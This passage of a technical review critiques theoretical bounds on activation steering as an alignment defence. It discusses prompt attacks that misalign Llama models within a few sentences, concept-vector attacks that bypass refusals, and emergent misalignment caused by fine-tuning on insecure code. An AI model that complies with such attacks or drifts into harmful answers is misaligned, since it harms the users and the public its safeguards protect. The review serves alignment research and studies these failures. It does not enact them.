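sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved source's, or below it. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) was between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. Take 30 and 10. The ill-behaved source then has a weight of about one in ten trillion, and for ε = 0.1 the formula asks for four sentences.

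A protective prompt placed before the attacker's text does not change the picture much. It only lengthens the attack needed, roughly in proportion to its own length. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, sentences sampled from a deliberately misbehaving copy of the model were enough to misalign the original after about three sentences, and the default safety prompt delayed this by about one. (The misbehaving copy was a stand-in, because there is no known way to extract the ill-behaved source from a real model.)

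The two theorems differ in which side acts last, as well as in whether the defender uses prompting or steering. The 2023 theorem fixes the defender's prompt and lets the attacker add as much text as necessary, whereas Corollary 1 fixes the attacker's prompt and lets the defender steer as strongly as necessary. Each result favours the side that acts last, so comparing them doesn't establish that steering is harder to undo than prompting.

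A fair comparison of the methods also fixes the steering coefficient. The steered model is then another language model, with constant vectors added at some of its layers. The 2023 theorem depends only on the mixture that a model's probabilities form, not on how the model computes them. If the steered model's probabilities still contain a distinguishable ill-behaved source, however small, long enough prompts can misalign it too. Steering might remove that source, but Theorem 1 doesn't show this. Corollary 1 establishes an advantage only for a defender who can see the prompt and raise the coefficient in response.

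Steering and prompting are not interchangeable. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered hidden state almost surely can't arise from any prompt. Only countably many prompts exist, so the hidden states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one practically never gives another. The proof covers random vectors and differences of means. It also covers vectors constructed to match a particular prompt's hidden state, because the match breaks at the next token.

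The theorem is about exact equality, so it doesn't show that prompts are powerless against steering. A prompt that reproduced a steered state to ten decimal places would count as a failure, even though the model would give the same answers. Tests by Mishra and colleagues on three models are more informative, because the nearest prompts they could construct were far from the steered states. But an attacker doesn't need to reproduce or cancel a steered state, only to find a prompt for which the misaligned tokens have the higher logits after steering. Mishra and colleagues draw a different lesson, that jailbreaking a model by steering is not evidence that prompts could do the same.

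### Answers of more than one token

So far a single token has decided whether an answer is aligned. To cover longer answers, Wolf and colleagues apply the bound at every step of generation. Their Theorem 6 concerns answers of at most N tokens and assumes that the margin condition holds at each step. If

r_e > [log(N/ε) + log((1 − B₀)/(1 + B₀))] / (Δλ)

then B for the whole answer is above 1 − 2ε.

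The argument allows each step a small chance of going wrong. Steering multiplies the odds of an aligned token by at least exp(Δλr_e), so a large enough coefficient brings the chance of a misaligned token at any one step below ε/N. Over N steps these chances add up to at most ε. The whole answer is then aligned with probability at least 1 − ε, and B is at least 1 − 2ε. (The factor of ½ doesn't come up, because this proof never leaves the odds.)

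For an answer of 100 tokens, with ε = 0.05 and B₀ = −0.5, the numerator is log 2000 + log 3, or 8.7. The coefficient must then exceed about 17 if Δλ is 0.5 and 2.9 if Δλ is 3. Wolf and colleagues obtained this range of Δλ, from 0.5 to 3, by fitting their curve to measured behaviour. The answer's length matters little by comparison. Going from 100 tokens to 1,000 adds 4.6 to the required coefficient if Δλ is 0.5 and 0.8 if Δλ is 3.

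The term containing B₀ is probably too cautious, because it uses the probability of going wrong over the whole answer as the probability of going wrong at each step. If a model produces an aligned 100-token answer a quarter of the time and the risk is spread evenly, it picks an aligned token 98.6% of the time at each step. Using that figure would lower the required coefficient from 17 to under 7. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly for refusals, however, because they depend so much on the first few words.

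In another respect, the term isn't cautious enough. Wolf and colleagues argue that an answer can't be more aligned than any single step of it, so B₀ for the whole answer can safely replace the behaviour expectation at each step. This is true on average over the partial answers the model might have written by then, but not for every partial answer. After the words "I can't help with that, but hypothetically", an unsteered model may be almost certain to comply. Such openings hardly affect B₀ if they are rare, but the formula has to hold after them too. Steering also changes how often they occur. A rigorous version would use the lowest behaviour expectation over all the partial answers that the steered model might produce.

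### When alignment belongs to the whole answer

A more basic objection is that tokens are often neither aligned nor misaligned. "Sure" usually begins a compliant answer, but it can also begin "Sure, I see why you're asking, but I won't help with this." Most of the words in a refusal, such as "the" and "with", are just as common in instructions for making a weapon. Theorem 6 requires a label for every token at every step, such that an answer is aligned exactly when all its tokens are.

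One such labeling could call a token misaligned if adding it makes the answer harmful, and call every other token aligned. An answer is then aligned as long as it contains no misaligned token. But this makes the margin condition very demanding, because nearly the whole vocabulary counts as aligned at a typical step, and the shift has to put every one of those tokens, including rare word fragments from other languages, ahead of the few misaligned ones. A single direction is less likely to separate aligned from misaligned tokens as the labels follow the meaning of the whole answer more closely.

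The 2023 framework avoids this difficulty by scoring whole sentences from −1 to +1, which it can do because it doesn't use the model's internals. Theorem 1 is about answer vectors, which only tokens have, but Wolf and colleagues still compare it with measurements on whole answers.

Shafran and Geva extend their covariance to longer outputs by adding up the effects on the next token and on each later one. A step may then lower the probability of concept tokens at some positions if it raises it more at others. But they add up these probabilities position by position, which doesn't give the probability that the answer as a whole is aligned. An answer that expresses regret ten times but also contains a working recipe for something harmful would have a high total.

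### Neutral and graded scores

Wolf and colleagues deal with part of the objection by allowing scores other than +1 and −1. Theorem 4 adds a score of 0 for neutral answers. It requires the shift to put every aligned token ahead of every misaligned token and every neutral one, with margin Δ, and gives the bound

B ≥ [B₀ + P₊(exp(Δλr_e) − 1)] / [1 + P₊(exp(Δλr_e) − 1)]

where P₊ is the probability of an aligned answer before steering. Like the original bound, it equals B₀ when there is no steering and tends to 1.

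In between, the formula can fail. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.1, complies with probability 0.5 and asks a neutral question with probability 0.4, so B₀ is −0.4. A shift raises the logits of the refusing tokens by 0.5, leaves those of the complying tokens unchanged and lowers those of the neutral tokens by 3. The condition holds with Δ|δr| = 0.5, and the formula gives a lower bound of −0.31 for B. But the neutral answers nearly disappear, and most of their probability goes to the complying tokens. Refusal rises to 24% and compliance to 73%, so B falls to −0.49 and the model's behaviour gets worse even though the condition is met.

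The proof treats neutral answers incorrectly. It assumes that they keep as much probability as the margin allows, which is the worst case only when B is positive. When B is negative, neutral answers keep it higher than it would otherwise be, so the worst case is that they have no probability. The formula is correct once exp(Δλr_e) is at least P₋/P₊, which is 5 in this example. B therefore still tends to 1, but steady improvement from the first small push is not guaranteed.

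Theorem 5 handles graded scores between −1 and +1. Choose a threshold b₊ and suppose that the shift separates the answers scoring above it from those scoring below it. Then

B ≥ (b₊P₊exp(Δλr_e) − P₋) / (P₊exp(Δλr_e) + P₋)

where P₊ and P₋ are now the probabilities, before steering, of scoring above and below the threshold. The proof counts every answer above the threshold as if it scored exactly b₊ and every answer below it as if it scored −1. With b₊ = 0.5 and P₊ = 0.3, the bound starts at −0.55, reaches 0.14 when Δλr_e is 2, and never exceeds 0.5. It is loose at the start, because the model's true B₀ may be much higher than −0.55, but it is valid throughout. Applied to the three-valued scores with a threshold just below 1, it also provides a sound replacement for Theorem 4: in the example with the neutral question it promises only that B is at least −0.69.

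## Why the steering shift might be expected to separate the answers

Steering vectors come from the hidden states of example texts, but Theorem 1 requires the resulting shift to separate answer vectors. Wolf and colleagues expect it to do so mainly because of how engineers construct steering vectors. The linear representation hypothesis and the way language models learn also support this expectation, but the support is much stronger when engineers add the vectors at the last layer than when they add them in the middle of the model, as they usually do.

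### What the construction guarantees

Wolf and colleagues describe steering vectors as classifiers of the hidden states at inner layers because the vectors come from contrasting positive and negative texts. Part of this follows from arithmetic when the steering vector v is a difference of means. The average inner product of v with the paired differences is then |v|², so the hidden states of the positive texts have a larger component along v, on average, than those of the negative texts.

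This would be true even if the labels were meaningless, because v is computed from the same pairs. If the differences were pure noise, the answers in each of n pairs in d dimensions would be separated along v, in the correct order, by about √(d/n) standard deviations, or 6.3 for 128 pairs in 5,120 dimensions. The vector would almost certainly order all 128 pairs correctly but do no better than chance on new pairs. The effect is weaker in real hidden states, which vary far more in some directions than in others.

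The choice of texts to contrast also matters. Wolf and colleagues built their racism vectors by contrasting two answers to a racist statement, one calling it false and racist and the other just "100%". For their harmfulness vectors, they instead contrasted requests of the form "Request: Can you [instruction]?", with harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set and harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. None of these texts contains a refusal. The direction can affect refusals only if the model tends to refuse requests that it represents as harmful, and in that case a push towards "harmful request" should produce more refusals, not more harm. There is less reason to expect a link between harmfulness and refusal in the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which they also steered, because it has had no safety training.

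So the construction gives a direction that orders certain texts, and Wolf and colleagues simply expect it to order answer vectors too.

### The linear representation hypothesis

It would be reasonable to expect the steering shift to separate aligned from misaligned answers if each concept had its own direction and the model used that direction for both texts and answers. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in their activations. It cites evidence for places and dates, and for a "truth direction" that distinguishes true statements from false ones across many topics. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* treats the hypothesis as the theoretical basis of steering.

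Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people use "linear representation hypothesis" in at least three senses. It can mean that the differences between matched pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", all point the same way, that a linear probe can read a concept, or that adding a vector changes one concept and leaves others alone. They proved how these senses are related for the last hidden state, which the model multiplies directly by the answer vectors.

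Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change on its own, such as the language of a word or the sex of the person the word refers to. A concept can have a direction among the answer vectors, which is the common direction of the differences between the vectors of matched words. It can also have a direction among the hidden states. This direction is found by comparing pairs of texts that change the probability of the target concept but not of any concept that can vary independently of it, and checking whether the differences between their hidden states all point the same way.

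A concept's hidden-state direction and answer-vector direction generally differ. Park and colleagues proved that the hidden-state direction has a positive inner product with the concept's own answer-vector direction, and an inner product of zero with the answer-vector direction of every concept that can vary independently of it. In the following made-up example, the answers differ in whether they refuse and whether they are in French.

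| Token | Type | Answer vector | Inner product with (1, 0) | Inner product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | misaligned | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Sorry | aligned | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Oui | misaligned | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Désolé | aligned | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |

The refusal direction among the answer vectors is (1, 0), because going from compliance to refusal adds (1, 0) in both languages. Going from English to French adds (2, 2). A shift along (1, 0) raises the logit of "Oui" more than that of "Sorry", so it fails to separate refusals from compliant answers. The hidden-state direction must have an inner product of zero with (2, 2), which makes it (1, −1), and this separates them perfectly. Park and colleagues also found that, if independent concepts are assumed to be uncorrelated across the vocabulary, multiplying the answer-vector direction by the inverse of the answer vectors' covariance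 matrix gives the hidden-state direction. In the example, this turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1).

In this ideal case, the hypothesis implies the separation that Theorem 1 needs. For example, two steps lead from the misaligned token "Oui" to the aligned token "Sorry". Changing the language turns "Oui" into "Sure" without moving it along the hidden-state direction. Changing compliance to refusal then turns "Sure" into "Sorry" and moves it forward. If such steps connect every misaligned token to every aligned one, all the aligned tokens are further along that direction than all the misaligned ones.

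But real contrast texts rarely differ in only one concept. Harmful instructions from AdvBench and ordinary requests from ShareGPT also differ in topic, length and style, so the difference between their averages will include all of these. Refusal doesn't have obvious matched words either. "Sorry" and "Sure" might be a pair, but "I" has no obvious compliant counterpart, because it begins both "I can't" and "I'd be happy to". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. note that many concepts have no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. They extend the theory to represent such concepts as vectors, and sets of alternatives as polytopes (shapes with flat sides), and test it on more than 900 related concepts. The extended theory covers more concepts, but it doesn't supply a list of aligned and misaligned tokens.

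The third sense of the hypothesis also can't give an independent reason to expect steering to work. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines an attribute as linear only if adding its direction makes the attribute more probable. Under this definition, an attribute for which steering failed would not count as linearly represented.

Training also does not determine lengths and angles. Multiplying all the answer vectors by an invertible matrix and all the last hidden states by the transpose of its inverse leaves every logit the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in what representations they treat as equivalent. Such a change does not affect whether the shift separates the answers, because that depends only on the inner products of the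 shift with the answer vectors, but it can change the margin, Δ. If the hidden states were ten times as long and the answer vectors a tenth as long, Δ would be a tenth of its old value and |δr| ten times as large. Only their product affects the probabilities, so comparing Δ alone between two models is not very informative.

### Evidence for directions related to alignment

Wolf and colleagues cite *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that opposing concepts are linearly separable in a model's hidden states. Xu and colleagues used a vector for the concept of safety to guide attacks that modified either the prompt or the model's internal representations. The attacks succeeded 99.14% of the time on average across seven open models, as judged by keyword matching for stock refusal phrases.

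A successful attack is more directly relevant to answer vectors than separability alone, because it must have made the refusing words less probable. However, it tests steering toward compliance, while a defender wants to steer toward refusal. If a small shift made every refusing token less probable relative to every complying one, the opposite shift would make them more probable, but a successful attack doesn't show that all of the tokens moved this way. Some of the same researchers later reported in *Steering LLMs Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* that they could switch a model's language in both directions, and that roles such as "Python expert" were also clearly separable.

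Separability can exist well before a model learns to refuse requests. *Beyond the Black Box* describes experiments with linear probes on pretraining checkpoints, in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early on. At that stage the model has only learned to predict text, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless texts may pick up a distinction that the model doesn't yet use to choose between refusing and complying.

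Work on emergent misalignment provides a more direct test. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct before any such training. The model wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a carefully cautious speaker. Because the response was identical both times, the difference between the hidden states reflected the speaker described in the prompt.

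From these differences Nadaf extracted the four main directions in each of four domains, including code and sports. The four resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. Adding a vector from the shared persona subspace to the original model made its answers increasingly misaligned as the dose grew, up to 45.4% of them, whereas a random vector of the same length had no such effect. In another experiment, fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the persona subspace from the hidden states throughout training reduced this to zero, and removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. (The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.)

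This is good evidence that directions computed from texts can control answers, though it comes from one model. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model rated it both badly aligned and reasonably coherent, so the effect wasn't just the model becoming incoherent. But Nadaf measured whole answers, and misalignment can increase a great deal without the shift separating every pair of tokens.

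### What a difference of means does to each token

Training might create these directions in the first place. Using a simplified model of how concepts produce text, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that predicting the next token and the built-in bias of gradient descent together favour linear representations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues obtain something more specific from their own simplified model, which has no inner layers: a formula for how steering changes the logit of each token. Let v be the difference between the average hidden states of the positive and negative contexts, without any rescaling. Then

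1. logit of z in context c = log p(z | c) + k(c)
2. change in logit of z = r_e × (average logit of z in positive contexts − average logit of z in negative contexts)
3. change in logit of z = r_e × (average log p(z | c) in positive contexts − average log p(z | c) in negative contexts) + a constant

The first line solves the softmax for the logits, and k(c) is the same for every token. The second line holds because a logit is an inner product with the hidden state, so averaging hidden states averages the logits. Substituting the first line into the second gives the third. The k(c) terms combine into a constant shared by all tokens, so they don't affect the probabilities.

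Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the bracket in the third line the token's log-odds, M(z). Since their model fits its training data perfectly, M(z) depends only on how often tokens follow each context in the data. The derivation also works for any model without a perfect fit, if p(z | c) is the model's own probability and the engineer both computes and adds the vector at the last hidden state. This ignores the final rescaling.

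The shift separates the answers exactly when every aligned token has a higher M(z) than every misaligned token, meaning that it is more typical of positive contexts relative to negative ones. In the simplified model, this always holds for the target concept because each token is more probable after contexts that share its concept than after others. M(z) is therefore positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest.

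Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to well-defined sets of tokens, and that the result can fail if probabilities vary freely between contexts. Words common in both kinds of context are enough to make it fail. Suppose the positive contexts lead up to refusals and the negative ones to compliant answers. For a new harmful request, "I" would begin a refusal and "The" would begin the instructions.

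| Token | Type | Typical probability in positive contexts | Typical probability in negative contexts | M(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | aligned | 30% | 1% | +3.4 |
| I | aligned | 20% | 25% | −0.2 |
| The | misaligned | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Sure | misaligned | 2% | 40% | −3.0 |

"I" is slightly more common at the start of compliant answers, because many of them begin "I'd be happy to help". Steering therefore lowers the logit of "I" relative to "The", and the margin condition fails. For common words M(z) is close to zero, so small chance differences in the chosen texts determine their order, and the condition could just as easily fail with the two words swapped.

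Rare tokens cause a different problem. Because M(z) averages logarithms, it is sensitive to contexts in which a token is practically impossible. If a token has a probability of one in a thousand in nine positive contexts and one in a billion in the tenth, the tenth context lowers M(z) by 1.4. Each unit of steering then multiplies the token's odds by a factor about four times smaller than it otherwise would, even though the model would almost never have produced the token in that context.

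The derivation also depends on where in the text the engineer records the hidden states. The last hidden state predicts the next token, so the vector favours tokens that come after the recorded position. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the states at the answer letter in their multiple-choice pairs. The text after the letter, perhaps a closing bracket, is likely to be much the same for "A" and "B", so a difference of means taken there at the last layer would probably do little to favour one letter over the other. The usual recipe makes more sense at an inner layer, where the hidden state may still carry information about which answer the text has just given, but the three-line derivation doesn't apply there.

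Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed vectors for 12 concepts in real models by averaging hidden states over whole passages, then listed the most probable next tokens under very strong steering. For joy these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", which fits the derivation well. For lying they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are words about lying. If someone asks for the capital of France, the lie would be "Rome", and the list doesn't show that steering made "Rome" more probable relative to "Paris". A vector can favour words related to a concept without separating the answers that show the behaviour from those that don't.

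### The comparison with preference training

Wolf and colleagues also relate steering to preference learning, in which a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the preferred one. They use a simple loss, minus the average of log(P(preferred) / P(rejected)). For single tokens, this log ratio is the difference between two logits, so a gradient step on the last hidden state gives

last hidden state ← last hidden state + η × average of (preferred answer vector − rejected answer vector)

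where η is the learning rate. (Their formula for the gradient lacks a minus sign, but the direction of the step is right.) This does connect steering with answer vectors. With only one pair, the step is along the difference between the two answer vectors, and the margin is the distance between them, which is the largest possible. With several pairs the step separates the averages, but particular tokens can still be on the wrong side.

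The comparison partly extends to inner layers. Let g be the difference between the preferred and rejected answer vectors, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change at an inner layer into a change in the last hidden state. A gradient step moves the inner hidden state by ηJᵀg, which changes the last hidden state by ηJJᵀg. The inner product of this change with g is η|Jᵀg|², which is never negative, so for a single query, a small gradient step at any layer never lowers the preferred token relative to the rejected one. Difference of means has no such guarantee because it doesn't take the later layers into account.

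On this basis Wolf and colleagues state that one iteration of gradient descent is equivalent to steering with r_e = η. This claim is too strong for actual training. They treat the hidden states as something the gradient can change directly, whereas real training changes the weights. The same weights process every query, and training usually changes the unembedding matrix too. The step also averages the inner-layer gradients over many queries, and J may be quite different for each, so the guarantee for a single query no longer holds. These vectors also do not have length 1, unlike those in the rest of their paper.

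Changing hidden states and changing weights can have very different effects. Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning, instead of from the hidden states, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal. The first training step on ordinary, harmless chat had a slightly higher cosine with the direction that favours misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code did.

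The most important limit is that engineers don't usually compute steering vectors from the gradients of a preference loss. The comparison shows that a good steering vector could come from those gradients, but not that a difference of means or a principal component is close to that vector. An engineer could check this by computing vectors both ways and comparing the shifts they produce.

### From an inner layer to the last

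The arguments so far either concern the last hidden state or, like the construction of the vector, concern an inner layer and stop there. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vectors added at different layers accumulate into a shift that separates the answers. Part of the vector certainly does arrive, since each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered hidden state, just before the final rescaling, as

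h + r_e v + R(r_e)

where h is the hidden state at the steered layer, r_e v is the steering vector carried forward unchanged, and R(r_e) is everything that the later layers add. R depends on r_e because those layers process an input that steering has changed. The shift is therefore r_e v plus the change in R, and it is this sum that has to separate the answers.

Each layer rescales its input first, so R stays bounded however large the coefficient becomes. The vector therefore determines the direction of the shift under very strong steering, while under weak steering the later layers may matter as much or more. For example, suppose v is (1, 0), which separates the refusing tokens "Sorry" (2, −1) and "Cannot" (1, −1) from the complying tokens "Sure" (−1, 3) and "Here" (−1, 2) in the first section, but the later layers respond by adding (0, 3r_e), up to a limit of (0, 3). This example omits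 the final rescaling for simplicity.

| Coefficient | Shift | Sorry | Cannot | Sure | Here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | −1 | −2 | +8 | +5 |
| 10 | (10, 3) | +17 | +7 | −1 | −4 |

The last four columns are the changes in the logits. At a coefficient of 1, steering strongly favours compliance, and it separates the answers correctly only above 6. Later layers could equally well help by turning a vector that doesn't separate the answers into a shift that does, since they are how a representation of "harmful request" could produce "Sorry".

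Experiments suggest that later layers change the outcome. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared the tokens that came to dominate under strong steering with those that had the most extreme values of M(z). The two generally matched at the final layer but not at intermediate ones. Steering early layers also produced fewer tokens related to the concept than steering middle or late layers, as expected if each further layer can transform the vector. Billa's finding that a probe can succeed at layers where steering does nothing is also consistent with later layers changing the outcome. Steering at an inner layer may still separate the answers, but this has to be measured because it doesn't follow from the derivation.

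### Objections to a single direction

Other critics doubt that a concept has a single direction. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes that researchers have found features that are not one-dimensional, and that much of what transformers do is highly non-linear. Nadaf's persona subspace needed four dimensions in each domain. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it appears. Park and colleagues predicted that concepts that vary independently should be at right angles under an appropriate measure of angle, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found this pattern almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't appear. This is not very surprising, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, typically with a cosine of about 0.016.

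In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to requiring concept directions to be at right angles. A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and steering one of those concepts will affect others. They conclude that steering is unreliable partly because of this geometry, so better estimates of the vector won't eliminate the unreliability.

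Gao and colleagues keep the idea that concepts are linear directions but drop the requirement that independent concepts be at right angles. For each input, they define a cylinder whose axis runs from the model's current representation to one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the target concept. A steering vector made from many examples won't point exactly along the axis, and they project most of the remainder onto a plane at right angles to it. Part of this remainder comes from the target concept and part from others. If the target concept contributes more than all the others combined, the vector falls in what they call a sensitive sector, and steering works well. Otherwise, other concepts weaken or delay the effect. Two vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore differ in how well they steer the model.

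Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of this sideways component but not which sector it falls in, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference between representations. If so, one could predict overall trends but not the result for a particular input. They report finding the cylindrical structure across 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods.

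Their argument about dimensions is correct, but it doesn't show how much concepts interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model could store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons and still read each one linearly. This is possible because the features' directions can be almost at right angles, so any two interfere only a little. Whether this interference adds up to a serious problem for steering depends on how many other concepts the answer tokens involve.

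The cylindrical account also conflicts less with Theorem 1 than with Park and colleagues' ideal of changing one concept and nothing else. The theorem requires only that the shift raise the logits of aligned answers more than those of misaligned ones, not that concepts be at right angles. It is also consistent with the puzzle that motivates the cylinder, that shifts at the same angle to the axis can have different effects. Suppose the axis is (1, 0) and an aligned answer vector minus a misaligned one is (1, −3). The shifts (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) make the same angle with the axis, but the first changes the difference in logits by −0.5 and the second by +2.5. These changes can be calculated from the shift and the answer vectors without knowing which concepts they are made of, so the unpredictability that Gao and colleagues describe disappears, at least for a single token.

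For the same reason, showing that a concept has no single direction would not refute the margin condition, which applies to each query separately. But it would remove much of the reason to expect the same steering vector to meet the condition across many queries.

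## Measurements of the separation and of its effect on behaviour

Wolf and colleagues tested their assumptions and the predicted curve on the pretrained Llama 2 13B and on its safety-trained chat version. They steered the pretrained model towards harmless and non-racist answers and the chat model towards harmful and racist ones. The chat experiments therefore apply the theorem with the labels swapped, so an "aligned" answer is one that shows the bad behaviour.

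Each steering vector was the first principal component of 128 paired differences. The racism vectors were added at 20 layers and the harmfulness vectors at nine. A coefficient of 2.5 adds a vector of length 2.5 at each of those layers, so the same coefficient steers the two behaviours by different amounts.

One vector did not work at first. Contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones gave a usable vector for the chat model, but it did not make the pretrained model refuse, because that model answers both kinds of request. According to the main text, Wolf and colleagues switched to contrasting aligned and misaligned responses to harmful instructions. (Their appendix instead describes the original recipe with its sign reversed.)

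They then estimated the constants in the theorem.

| Quantity | Measured on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| λ | exam questions | 40–60 |
| Δλ, from tokens | three harmful instructions per model | 0.1–0.3 |
| Δλ, from behaviour | 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements | 0.5–3 |

To estimate λ, they steered with the racism vectors while the models answered law, genetics and computer science questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. For small coefficients, the length of Uδr, the change in the whole list of logits, grew linearly with the coefficient. Assumption 1 requires linear growth in the length of δr instead. The unembedding matrix U stretches some directions more than others, so linear growth in one length implies linear growth in the other only if the shift keeps its direction. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a length of 50 for Uδr corresponds to a typical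 change of about 0.28 in each logit.

For the first estimate of Δλ, they took three instructions from AdvBench for each model, with 40 "good" and 40 "bad" tokens. As they increased the coefficient, the centre of the good answer vectors moved further ahead of the centre of the bad ones along the shift. They drew a straight line underneath this curve and used its slope, 0.1 to 0.3, as the estimate. (The main text gives 0.1 to 0.4.)

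The second estimate of Δλ comes from the models' full responses to AdvBench instructions and to racist statements from StereoSet, a data set of stereotypes. Behaviour expectation (B) followed a tanh-like curve, and the fit gave a Δλ of 0.5 to 3. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive for every behaviour, but it moderately reduced accuracy on unrelated questions. The appendix adds behaviour curves for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the assumptions were tested only on the Llama 2 models.

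### Why the two estimates differ

The two ranges for Δλ do not overlap, and their extremes differ by a factor of 30. Wolf and colleagues attribute this difference to the method. The straight line must stay below the distance curve over the whole range of coefficients, so the flattest part of the curve limits the line's slope. Most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range, where the distance grows faster.

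This explanation may be right, but it fits poorly with the theory. If the shift grew in proportion to the coefficient and kept its direction, the distance would also be proportional to the coefficient, so its slope would be constant. The explanation works only to the extent that the shift departs from this pattern.

The disagreement is probably wider than the table shows. The theorem in the main text lacks a factor of ½. If Wolf and colleagues fitted the formula as printed there, a fitted value of 0.5 to 3 means that the log odds rise by 1 to 6 per unit of the coefficient.

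Another possible cause is that the cluster distance weights all 40 tokens in a group equally, whereas behaviour depends on the few that the model is likely to produce. Suppose each unit of steering moves the most probable refusing token ahead of the most probable complying one by 2, but moves the other 39 pairs apart by only 0.2. The average over all 40 pairs is then about 0.25. But if those two tokens hold nearly all the probability, the log odds of refusal rise by nearly 2. In a full response, steering also acts on every token after the first.

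These results are consistent with Theorem 1, which gives a lower bound, so behaviour can improve faster than the margin guarantees. A curve fitted to behaviour therefore does not measure the margin.

For the harmfulness curves, the fitted number may not measure how fast the log odds change. Wolf and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so each instruction gets one fixed response at any given coefficient. They acknowledge that the response to each instruction therefore flips in a single step, and that the curve is smooth only because it averages over 100 instructions whose responses flip at different coefficients.

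The slope of such an average depends on how widely the flipping points are spread. An instruction whose log odds of a refusal start at −1 and rise by 0.5 per unit of the coefficient flips at a coefficient of 2, and so does one whose log odds start at −10 and rise by 5 per unit. A set of instructions like the first and a set like the second could produce identical curves, although steering separates the answers ten times as fast in the second set. Averaging distorts curves from sampled answers less severely, but it still flattens them, because the average of many steep S-curves with different midpoints is a shallower S-curve.

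### What the cluster distances leave untested

The margin condition concerns the worst pair of tokens, but the cluster distance is a mean. Wolf and colleagues describe their measurement as similar to the condition "but with mean instead of min". The condition could therefore fail even when the measured distance is large.

In the exam-question data, the change that the harmfulness vectors made to the difference between two probable tokens' logits had a standard deviation of about 0.5 per unit of the coefficient in the chat model and 0.1 in the pretrained one. If the tokens vary independently, the standard deviation for a single token is about 0.35 and 0.07, respectively. Among 40 normally distributed values, the highest and the lowest each lie about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. If the good and bad tokens varied as much on harmful instructions, the worst pair would therefore fall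 short of the mean distance by roughly 1.5 in the chat model and 0.3 in the pretrained one. With a mean distance of 0.1 to 0.3, the margin would be clearly negative in the chat model and at best zero in the pretrained one. The tokens may vary less on harmful instructions, where the vector is more relevant, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

A second problem, which Wolf and colleagues do not discuss, is that their token labels partly presuppose the separation they are supposed to test. The two groups were the model's top 40 tokens with steering and its top 40 without, on the reasoning that the model is aligned in one case and misaligned in the other. But a token that enters the top 40 only under steering does so because steering raised its logit relative to other tokens.

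Even a vector that changes logits at random would produce some separation under this procedure. Suppose its changes have the standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.07 given above, the unsteered logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the experimenter draws up the two lists at a coefficient of 2.5. The tokens on the steered list would then gain on those on the unsteered list by about 0.4 per unit in the chat model and 0.02 in the pretrained one, and the gap would grow linearly. These figures are only rough, because real logits are not normally distributed. But selection alone could plausibly account for everything measured in the chat model, though probably not in the pretrained one.

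The sample is also only three instructions per model, which is enough to show that the distance sometimes grows but not how often it fails to. The finding that steering changed the models' behaviour is unaffected by these limitations, because the scores for full responses do not depend on the token lists. It remains uncertain whether steering did so by separating the answers with a margin.

### The shape of the response

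An S-shaped curve is limited evidence for the margin condition. With one aligned and one misaligned token, any shift that keeps its direction and grows in proportion to the coefficient produces such a curve, whether the probability of the aligned token rises or falls. The shape therefore tests Assumption 1 and the constancy of the direction, but only the sign of the slope tests Assumption 2.

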